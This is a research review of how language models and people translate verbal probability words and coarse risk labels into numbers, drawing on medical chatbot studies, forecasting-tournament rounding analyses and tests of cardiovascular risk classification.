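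Health professionals seem to agree more on the order of probability words than on the numbers they stand for. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller gave physicians, medical students and other professionals verbal descriptions of the chance that a patient has a symptom, and asked them for a number. The three groups gave nearly the same median values. For seven expressions that the researchers compared with an earlier study, the order matched but the numbers did not.

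The official scale for drug labels differs sharply from these estimates. The European Commission requires manufacturers to group side effects under frequency words, each covering a tenfold range. A "rare" side effect affects at least 1 in 10,000 patients but fewer than 1 in 1,000, and a "common" one affects at least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10. Lay readers' average estimate for "rare" is a hundred times the top of the official range for that word. Andreadis and colleagues combined two large studies, with 1,053 participants, and found that about 70% of interpretations fell outside the official definition.

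For these words, a model's answer can't be close to both ordinary usage and the official scale. The human benchmark also depends on how researchers build it. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares models with people, averages figures from several earlier studies. Where one study gave a range of 55 to 85% for "likely", the benchmark uses the midpoint, 70%, and it spreads another study's seven-point scale evenly over 0 to 100%. Both choices are reasonable, but they are the same kind of conversion that the hospital's programmer made for "Moderate". A gap of a few percentage points between a model and people may therefore come from the benchmark.

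### Four chatbots and ten medical words

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested how chatbots interpret the probability words that patients encounter. In March 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated pat
ients' questions about ten such terms, varying how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

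The chatbots often abstained from giving a number. Across 800 prompts each, ChatGPT abstained 93.5% of the time, Gemini 93.0%, Grok 76.1% and Claude 30.9%. A severe condition multiplied the odds of abstaining by 3.25, and anxious wording by 4.63. Claude abstained on 42.8% of the anxious questions. A worried patient with a serious illness was therefore the least likely to get a number, even though most groups in the review by Andreadis and colleagues preferred numbers, alone or with words.

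In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the chatbots to give a single probability every time. The table compares the chatbots' answers to calm questions about mild conditions with the pooled human averages and the official bands.

| Term | People's average | Official band | Chatbots' average | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
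| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1 to 1% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | none | 19.2% | 18.0%, 20.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | none | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1 to 10% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 60.1% | 10% or more | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |
| Probable | 69.9% | none | 69.5% | 63.0%, 75.0% |
| Likely | 71.9% | none | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |
| Usual | 75.4% | none | 42.0% | 15.1%, 52.5% |
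| Very likely | 84.3% | none | 82.2% | 77.0%, 90.0% |

The chatbots agreed closely with people and with each other on "unlikely", "probable" and "likely". They disagreed most on "common", "possible" and "usual". This may be partly because "common" has one meaning in ordinary speech and another on drug labels, and a model's training text will include plenty of both.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to lay usage than to the official guidance. For "common", their example, this holds for only two of the four chatbots. ChatGPT's 38.5% and Gemini's 65.5% are nearer to the lay average, but Claude's 16.5% and Grok's 24.5% are nearer to the official ceiling of 10%. The claim is easier to defend for "uncommon", where all four were closer to the lay figure than to the official ceiling of 1%, though Grok only barely. Still, all four put "common" above its official band and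 "rare" at more than ten times the top of its band.

Averaging the four chatbots' answers also hides oddities in their individual scales. Claude gave 15.0% for "uncommon", 15.1% for "usual" and 16.5% for "common", although most readers would take these words to mean very different probabilities. All three were below its 20.5% for "unlikely". Grok put "possible" at 13.8%, below its 18.5% for "unlikely". A conversion table made with one of these chatbots and used with another could therefore change the order of two risks as well as their size.

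Suppose a drug gives 5% of patients a headache, so its leaflet correctly calls headaches "common", and software uses a chatbot to convert that word into a probability. Claude's 16.5% would add about 0.013 to the Brier score under the formula in the previous section. Gemini's 65.5% would add about 0.37, some 28 times as much, solely because it interprets "common" differently.

In 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, the chatbot also gave a significantly different figure when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious. People also adjust for severity, though modestly. In the pooled studies, they took "rare" to mean 10.1% for a severe event and 14.1% for a mild one. Jackson and colleagues ran these tests in March 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. The effect of a patient's tone is worth testing again, because a fixed conversion table cannot account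 for it.

### Everyday words, from two models to nineteen

A slightly earlier study outside medicine, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people who had answered the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), an internet survey mainly of undergraduates. The models' answers differed significantly from people's on 11 and 12 of the 17 probability expressions. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median, but its medians for "almost certain" and "about even" were identical to the human ones. GPT-4, the more capable model, was usually further from people's answers than GPT-3.5.

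*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reported more favourable results. The researchers gave 94 people sentences in which a named speaker calls something likely, doubtful and so on, and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. The statements could not be checked, for example that somebody's boss has two pets. Seven of ten models matched the most popular human answers better than a typical person did.

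The two findings are compatible. Tang and colleagues counted any difference that a statistical test could detect, including one of 5 points. Belem and colleagues rewarded models for giving the typical answer, which favours a model that gives it every time over a group of people who disagree. Their models' answers were indeed bunched more tightly than people's. A hospital might welcome the consistency, but it means that a model's single number for "likely" conceals how differently patients will hear the word. (A later section considers keeping the whole spread of answers for a phrase in place of one number.)

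Belem and colleagues also found that the numbers models gave to uncertainty expressions depended on whether the statement was true, which a test of isolated words would have missed. On trivia with known answers, the six best models gave the same expressions numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" and close to 6 for "uncertain". The question was about the speaker's opinion, so the truth should not have mattered, and it affected people's answers much less. Nearly all the models showed the same bias on 400 further statements.

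This could affect software that reads medical notes. If a doctor writes that pneumonia is "possible" but a model rates it as very unlikely given the rest of the record, the model may report a lower probability than the doctor meant. That could improve the forecast if the model is right. But the figure would mix the doctor's opinion with the model's estimate, and anyone who took it as the doctor's opinion alone and combined it with the model's own forecast might count the model's estimate twice. The study did not include medical notes, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

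Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested expressions of probability on their own, without a speaker or a statement. They gave eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models, ranging from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. They asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and repeated each question ten times. They used the averages from Mosteller and Youtz as their human benchmark.

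On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave almost exactly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is itself a poor guide, because few people mean 37%. According to Petridis and colleagues, some take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others take it to mean about half.

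Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. We can estimate the difference from pairs of opposites. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100 because, as Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, positive words usually sit closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. The models' averages add up to about 95.7, which is 10.7 points more, or a little over 5 points per word. The same calculation gives under 4 points each for "probable" and "improbable", and about 1.4 each for the two "very" phrases.

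The abstract describes this shift as an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the paper's tests found that models gave significantly too high numbers for both positive and negative words, under both prompts. When models gave only a number, the extra inflation for negative words averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and the two significance tests were borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.067). When models also had to explain their answers, the difference was not significant. Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry suggestive rather than established, so it would be premature to correct the numbers for "unlikely" but not those for "likely".

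Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to people's answers or to each other's, and it sometimes made them worse. GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, occasionally rated "impossible" at 50%, and at least once at 90%, after reversing the scale in its explanation. The model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text, not the probability the phrase expresses.

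In the medical experiment, by contrast, the chatbots gave much lower numbers than people did for "possible" (30.0% against 43.3%), "common" and "rare". The two studies used different prompts, largely different models and different human averages, and any of these could explain why the shift was upward in one and downward in the other. So a simple correction, such as subtracting 5 points from whatever a model gives, won't work in practice. The newer studies give stronger evidence than those of 2024 that models rank the words in the right order, but they also make it more doubtful that each word corresponds to a single number.

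### There and back again

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model translates consistently between numbers and words. They gave it a number and asked for a word or short phrase, then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. If a model translates 80 as "likely" and "likely" as 75, the round-trip error is 5 points. They tested each model 150 times this way.

| Model or strategy | Average round-trip error (points) |
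|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |

Four small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Mistral 7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Within the families compared, larger versions mostly did better, though this could be partly luck because each family had so few models. Anyone planning to run a small model on a hospital's own computers should check how well it does on this task before relying on its risk words.

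Some error is unavoidable when a vocabulary is limited. If a model has only *k* values to choose from, and the original numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average error can't be lower than

25 / *k* points

If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average error with *k* labels is smallest when the labels divide the scale into *k* equal bands and each label is read as the midpoint of its band. That error is a quarter of a band's width, or 8.3 percentage points with three labels. GPT-5.5, free to choose its own phrases, had only about half that error. So if a capable model has a reasonable estimate, restricting it to Low, Moderate and High can discard detail that its ordinary vocabulary would have kept. Patient risks are not spread evenly, however, and for a rare event most of them would fall in the lowest band.

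A low round-trip error shows only that a model converts between words and numbers consistently. A model that used "unlikely" for 70% and converted it back to 70% would have no round-trip error, but it would mislead readers, who take "unlikely" to mean less than 50%.

### Choosing a phrase for a known probability

Models that write risk reports have to turn an estimate into a word. Tang and colleagues tested a simple version of this with GPT-4. They gave it 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked which of five phrases best described the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all their consistency metrics. But it scored well on one metric by repeating the same phrase as the true chance rose, and its score dropped steeply when the metric required the phrase to change too.

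Cerda-Mardini and colleagues avoided rewarding that behaviour in their experiment with simulated predictions. The models chose from seven likelihood phrases, and the predictions' most likely values ran from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. The settings included cancer, floods, gambling and restaurant recommendations. The experiment's "calibration" score is closer to a test of ranking than of calibration.

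To calculate the score, one takes all pairs of cases that received different phrases and counts how often the stronger phrase went with the larger value. Ties count half, so choosing phrases at random would give about 0.5. The result is then multiplied by a penalty for a narrow vocabulary,

log(number of phrases used) / log(7)

so a model that used only two phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.36.

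A model can get a perfect score of 1 while choosing absurd phrases. For example, it could move up one phrase at each step, from "exceptionally unlikely" at 5% to "very likely" at 55%, and then say "virtually certain" for everything from 65% upwards. It would call a 45% chance "likely", but would still score 1 because it uses all seven phrases and never puts them in the wrong order.

| Model | Score for likelihood | Score for uncertainty |
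|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4's score of 0.96 for likelihood therefore means that it used nearly all the phrases and ordered the cases almost perfectly. A separate check better measures whether the phrases matched the right numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared each choice with the midpoint of a published range for that phrase, taken partly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, and the other models by 24 to 41. An error of 24 points could turn a 50% chance into a phrase that stands for 74%. Most of the other models were small, so the results are better evidence about the limits of small models than about language models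 in general.

When models had to choose the words, all nine tended to overstate the likelihood, although GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01. Such phrases would lead readers to overestimate the risk, but Petridis and colleagues warn of the opposite error. They reason that models attach higher numbers to words than people do, so a person who reads a model's "side effects are unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the model's estimate. This assumes that a model uses the same scale for writing words as for reading them. The studies used different human standards, so it is not settled whether readers would overestimate or underestimate the risk, and a test of how models read words can't replace a test of how they write them.

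GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on uncertainty, meaning the precision of the prediction. It gave the same answer every time it saw the same case, but it used only a few middling phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates. The score depends partly on how the researchers defined uncertainty. They used a hypothetical sample size, where a larger sample means a narrower spread. When they ranked the cases by the spread itself, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

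Giving the models the most likely value and the sample size directly did not help. GPT-5.4 performed exactly as before, and several small models did slightly worse, though the setting of the question now mattered less. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words. This is convincing for likelihood, since a model given the figure 25% has nothing left to estimate. It is less convincing for uncertainty, because the hypothetical sample sizes ran from 50 to 950 and the prompt did not define whether 450 should count as "somewhat certain" or "highly certain", which many statisticians would also hesitate to decide.

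The researchers repeated the test with five phrases instead of seven, which is closer to a three-label scale. Having fewer phrases did not reliably make the task easier. GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell from 0.96 to 0.79, while DeepSeek-R1 7B's rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

### The words Low, Moderate and High

None of these experiments asked a model what probability it attaches to Low, Moderate or High. People have given numbers for some of these words, and the numbers vary widely. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a scale that one health authority recommended for medical risks, in which anything above 1% is high, 0.01% to 1% is moderate, and anything below 0.01% is low. Students and doctors, by contrast, took "high risk" to mean about 40 to 50% and "low risk" to mean about 5 to 10%, so the risks they called low would fall well within the scale's high category.

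The meaning of "high" also depends on the event. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, researchers interviewed members of the public about their ten-year risk of breast or colon cancer and asked what they would consider high for themselves. Answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, with 10% the most common, and over half the participants were unclear about why they chose their number. If a model learned "high" from people like these, there may be no single figure to recover, even with a perfect method of asking.

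The experiment closest to the labels themselves is *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which had models answer HIGH or LOW to questions about clinical risk. It used token probabilities, adding up the probability of every spelling of HIGH (such as "High" and "high") and doing the same for LOW. The result is the share that goes to HIGH:

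P(HIGH) = probability of HIGH / (probability of HIGH + probability of LOW)

The share given to HIGH measures how strongly the model favours that label over the other. It can be mistaken for the patient's risk because it also runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model leans towards HIGH. Suppose a model treats any ten-year risk of 10% or more as high, as the American heart guideline does, and estimates a patient's risk at 25%. That is well above the threshold, so the model should give HIGH a share close to 1, perhaps 0.98. Software that stored this as a 98% chance of a heart attack or stroke would overstate the estimated risk by 73 percentage points, although the model had made no mistake.

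Someone could easily run the bare-word test of Petridis and colleagues with "High risk" as the expression. If every model and every person answered 75%, a patient who read the label would understand it the way the model usually uses it. A programmer would also have a better reason to enter 75% in the table than that it is the midpoint of a band. But this agreement would not make 75% the event rate among patients with that label, because the test involves no patients or outcomes. In the previous section's worked example, the event rate under High was 49% in one population and 15% in another, although the word meant the same thing in both.

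These experiments are also weakest at the low end of the scale, where many patients' risks lie. In the hospital data used to test MedJev, for example, 2.6% of patients died. Petridis and colleagues asked for whole percentages, Belem and colleagues' participants answered in steps of 5 points, and the lowest value that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues simulated was 5%. Good results in all three experiments would not show whether a model can distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one.

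## Forecasting tournaments and the cost of coarse categories

Rounding forecasts to a coarser scale can test whether a forecaster is able to tell 1% from 4%, or 60% from 70%. If the forecaster's score doesn't get worse, the extra detail added nothing. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) applied this test to 888,328 forecasts that people made about world events.

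The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a series of tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study includes 1,832 people and 380 yes-or-no questions, with a separate analysis of "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year, who generally stayed ahead in later years.

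Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, so on a scale of three equal bands every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They then calculated the percentage change in each question's Brier score. The three bands stand for low, moderate and high confidence, which intelligence analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The study also used two seven-band scales from official guidance on words such as "unlikely", and a two-band scale for phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

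| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven unequal bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, mean | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Everyone, median | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone, mean | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams, mean | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
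| Superforecasters, median | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The percentages show how much worse the scores became. All of them are statistically significant except the 1.9%.

### Why the best forecasters lose the most

The loss of 236% is easy to misread, because rounding can cause a very large percentage loss when the original forecast was nearly right. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen. The score is 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 16.7% raises it to 0.028, about 70 times as much. If another forecaster gave the same event 30%, rounding to 16.7% improves the score from 0.09 to 0.028.

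Friedman and colleagues averaged these percentages over questions, so a few questions with scores near zero can dominate the mean. The 236% therefore doesn't apply to the superforecasters' average score of 0.093, where it would give 0.31, worse than answering 50% to every question. For a calibrated forecast, the expected loss from rounding to the midpoint of a band is the squared distance to that midpoint. With three equal bands, that distance is at most 16.7 points, so the expected loss can't exceed 0.028.

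The medians give a better idea of the size of the loss. For superforecasters, 54.7% of 0.032 is about 0.018, while for the whole group 7.3% of 0.121 is about 0.009. This rough calculation suggests that the loss from using three bands is about twice as large for superforecasters as for the whole group, not twenty times as large.

Reducing forecasts to three labels loses more accuracy when the forecasts are good. A hospital that replaces a poor model with an excellent one, but keeps the same three labels and midpoints, could lose much of the improvement.

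### Finer bands near 0 and 100%

The unequal scale has its narrowest bands at the ends. *Returns to Precision*, a set of slides by Mellers on the same research, lists the bands as 1 to 5%, 5 to 20%, 20 to 45%, 45 to 55%, 55 to 80%, 80 to 95% and 95 to 99%. Friedman and colleagues put forecasts of 0 and 100% into the outermost bands. A forecast of 1% becomes 3% on this scale, but 7.1% on the scale of seven equal bands. If the forecast was calibrated, changing it to 3% adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, and changing it to 7.1% adds 0.0038.

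Narrow bands at the ends of the probability scale protect the forecasts that lose the most from rounding, and superforecasters had the most to gain from them. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven equal bands, the superforecasters' average loss was 85.8% for forecasts in the lowest band and only 1.8% for those around 50%.

The unequal scale has to make the "unlikely" and "likely" bands wider. Friedman and colleagues note that this makes a majority of forecasts worse, even though the average loss falls. Untrained people working alone gained nothing from the unequal scale. Their mean loss was 0.5% on both scales, and their median loss was higher with unequal bands (0.6% against 0.2%).

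For rare clinical events, almost every patient is at the low end. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a 1% risk of dying in hospital and the other 100 have a 17% risk. The base rate is then 2.6%, as in the MedJev data. If a model knew each patient's risk and software rounded it, the expected scores would be:

| Forecast | 900 patients at 1% | 100 patients at 17% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1% | 17% | 0.0230 |
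| Seven unequal bands | 3% | 12.5% | 0.0236 |
| Base rate for everyone | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.0253 |
| Seven equal bands | 7.1% | 21.4% | 0.0266 |
| Three equal bands | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0451 |

Seven equal bands separate the two groups perfectly but still score worse than giving everyone the base rate. The poor score comes from using the band midpoints as probabilities, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. With three equal bands, both groups are labelled Low, so no single probability for that label can score better than 0.0253.

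Friedman and colleagues also replaced each forecast with the average forecast in its band, and their findings held, so bad midpoints alone don't explain why the tournament forecasts lost accuracy.

Even the unequal scale, which was designed for political forecasts, would put patients at 1.5% and 4.5% in the same band. A scale for a rare clinical event needs narrow bands in the range where patients' risks and the decision thresholds fall. The American heart guideline divides ten-year risk this way.

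### How much precision is worth having?

Typical forecasters lose so little accuracy by using seven bands instead of exact percentages that the extra precision is arguably pointless. Some analysts even consider exact percentages misleading, because a forecast of 12% looks calculated even when it is a guess.

Lewis replies in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that rounding is a bad way to express doubt. If someone's best guess for the risk of a famine is 12%, rounding it to 10% introduces an error of a sixth into every later calculation that multiplies by the rounded figure. If a decision depends on the difference between 10% and 12%, it is sensible to look for better evidence, but if there is no time for that, the unrounded guess is still better. Lewis suggests stating the doubt separately, for example by giving 12% and adding that another five hours' work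 would probably move the figure by 6 points.

This argument is convincing when a number feeds into a calculation, but it matters less when only one person will read the number. Lewis accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of words.

The results also depend on sample size. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bands at which the loss was no longer statistically detectable. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bands. For an ordinary forecaster of average skill, their simplest regression implies between three and four, close to the three bands that Low, Moderate and High provide. But people who had answered more questions also needed more bands. They may have learned from experience, or the extra data may have made small losses easier to detect, and the study's data don't show which explanation is right.

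Where rounding seems harmless, Lewis thinks it more likely that a loss went undetected. People's judgement probably doesn't come in neat steps of 10 points, so a shift from 10% to 12% can carry a little information even if nobody has enough data to prove it. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10 points made them significantly worse. A passage from the book *Superforecasting*, quoted by Econlib (2015), extends this finding to the nearest 5 points, but Lewis reads the underlying research as showing no significant loss there.

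Rounding can sometimes improve accuracy, though, so Lewis goes too far in saying that it definitely shouldn't. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal bands, the median score for the whole group improved by 0.5% after rounding. Many of these forecasts were probably too extreme, and rounding them to the midpoints moved them towards the centre. Correcting the overconfidence directly would be better, since rounding also moves the extreme forecasts that were right.

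The choice of scoring rule matters most at these extremes. The Brier score penalizes a 6-point error equally anywhere on the scale. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes moving a calibrated 1% forecast to 7% nearly six times as much as moving a calibrated 50% forecast to 56%. Its penalty is infinite if an event forecast at 0% happens. About 19% of the tournament forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, so Friedman and colleagues changed these to 1% and 99% before applying the logarithmic score.

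With logarithmic scoring, rounding improved the whole group's median score by 7.5% in the two outermost bands but made it worse in the other five. Superforecasters' median scores got worse in all seven. The general finding therefore holds under both scoring rules, but the advice for an overconfident forecaster near 0% depends on which rule is used. Tests of risk labels for rare events should use both.

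Friedman and colleagues also checked whether the losses came from easy questions that were about to be settled, but the losses were generally consistent across time horizons. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to receive about an hour's training in probability, and they could reliably use more bands than the others. Education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers had accounted for forecasting skill.

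### Language models and the rounding test

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test on language models' forecasts of world events, though a hospital study covered later measured the loss from grouping a model's probabilities into bands. The test would be easy, because anyone who has saved a model's probabilities and the outcomes can round the probabilities and score them again without rerunning the model. For example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) collected 4,825 forecasts on 965 news questions from each version of an open model for *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Training the model with the Brier score as the reward improved that score from 0.186 to 0.165. If models follow the human pattern, coarse labels will lose more accuracy as forecasts improve in this way.

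In the closest experiment, Dai and Wang (2026, *Beyond 0–100*) asked models to answer quiz questions and state their confidence on scales of different lengths. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, each of the six main models used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up at least 78% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

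Dai and Wang then measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. All the models did worst with a scale of 0 to 5, and better with 0 to 20 than with 0 to 100. On their measure of efficiency, where 1 means that the confidence ratings capture all the available information, GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 with 0 to 5, 0.95 with 0 to 20 and 0.92 with 0 to 100. This suggests that six levels are too few for a good model and 101 are more than it can use. The result doesn't establish the right number of levels for patient risks, because separating right answers from wrong ones tests only ranking and the experiment involved no future events.

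Telling models to avoid round numbers doesn't seem to help. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried this with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 forecasting questions. The Brier score got worse by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. These models are old by now, but the result makes sense, because asking for an unusual number may change a model's answer from 40% to 37% but gives it no new information about the event.

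### Scoring forecasts made only in words

The rounding test works only on numerical forecasts. If a forecaster says only that something has "a fair chance", nobody can tell whether 30% or 60% would have been a better forecast than the one intended. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried to solve this by asking readers to infer the probabilities.

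The researchers took 14 political forecasting documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates, and extracted 237 predicted events. Several readers estimated the probability that the document implied for each event, setting aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, then judged whether each event had happened. These judgments were sometimes difficult. One document implied that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in Iraq. The three readers put the implied probability at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two judges disagreed about whether Turkey had done so.

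For the 187 events that the judges could settle, the inferred probabilities differed from the event rates by an average of 11 percentage points. For example, of the 51 events that readers put at about 90%, 41 happened (80%). Forecasts averaged 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not, which looks like poor discrimination. Lehner and colleagues attribute this partly to the documents, whose writers preferred uncertain topics and described what they expected to happen rather than what they didn't.

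The readers did most of their work years after the forecasts were made, so they might have known what had happened. Lehner and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated the results, since calibration was about as good for the three documents that people read before the outcomes were known. The influence of readers' own opinions is harder to rule out. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on a later study that used inferred probabilities, reports that these probabilities were strongly correlated with the readers' personal forecasts. It therefore questions whether the probabilities reliably reflected what the reports implied.

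The same difficulty would arise if a hospital asked three nurses what probability a model's "Moderate" label represented and used their average as the forecast. A poor score could result from the model's labels or from the nurses' interpretation of them. Lehner and colleagues had little choice but to use such estimates, because the wording of forecasts differed between documents. A hospital whose model uses the same three labels for thousands of patients can instead measure how often the event occurs under each label.

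## Tests against guideline categories and expert grades

Counting events under each label is slow when the forecast is a ten-year risk of heart attack, so many researchers use a test that needs no follow-up. They collect or invent patient cases, take the correct label for each from a guideline or a panel of experts, and check how often a language model gives the same label. This measures the model's agreement with the guideline or the experts.

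The usual measure is weighted kappa, the agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger disagreements (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). With quadratic weights, the most common kind,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between the labels / average squared distance expected by chance)

Mistaking the lowest of three classes for the highest therefore counts four times as much as mistaking it for its neighbour.

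### Thirty invented patients

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models this way. A cardiologist wrote 30 outpatient notes in Portuguese and translated them into English. Each model had to extract the risk factors from each note, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the risk and choose Low-to-moderate, High or Very high. SCORE2 is a European equation for the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. It did not apply to ten patients, who had conditions such as diabetes for which the guideline assigns a class directly. The prompt left out the equation and the thresholds, so the models had to supply both from their training.

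Three other cardiologists set the correct labels. They disagreed at first on three of the 30 patients. After discussion, they put 5 patients in the lowest class, 13 in High and 12 in Very high.

The models extracted the standard risk factors almost perfectly but were much worse at choosing the risk label. Their F1 scores for extraction, which fall when a model misses or invents a factor, were between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1.

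| Model | Weighted kappa | Correct labels | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 67% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 58% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 62% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 63% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 57% | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.57 | 60% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.56 | 52% | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 55% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
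| Grok-3 | 0.45 | 53% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 | 58% | 37.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.40 | 42% | 47.3% | 7.3% |

Ten of the eleven models underestimated the class more often than they overestimated it. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only 30 patients. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's kappa runs from 0.44 to 0.84, which includes the score of every other model except GPT-5 Nano. The language of the notes made no significant difference.

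Two systems can get the same share of labels right and have different kappas. A system that labeled every patient "High" would be right for 13 of the 30 (43%) and have a kappa of zero. GPT-5 Nano was right about as often, but its kappa was 0.40 because its labels tended to be higher when the correct label was higher. GPT-5 lost some accuracy because it reasonably declined to classify four notes that did not give the patient's smoking status, which SCORE2 requires, and the researchers counted these as errors.

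Eight doctors also labelled the Portuguese notes. Their kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and pooling all their answers gave 0.52. Five models matched or exceeded that level according to the paper's text, but eight did according to its table. Reaching it is a modest achievement, given how much the doctors disagreed. No doctor confused the lowest class with the highest, but six of the models did at least once.

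### Small errors near a boundary

The models' estimates of the SCORE2 risk were off by an average of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. That sounds small, but the bands are narrow. *Beyond SCORE2*, a review of risk assessment in Romania, lists the thresholds in the 2021 European guideline:

| Age | Low-to-moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | below 2.5% | 2.5% to under 7.5% | 7.5% or more |
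| 50 to 69 | below 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% or more |
| 70 and over | below 7.5% | 7.5% to under 15% | 15% or more |

A 55-year-old woman with a SCORE2 risk of 5.8% is in the High class. A model that estimates her risk at 4.3% is only 1.5 points too low, but it will put her in the lowest class. If her risk were 7.5%, the same error would not change her label.

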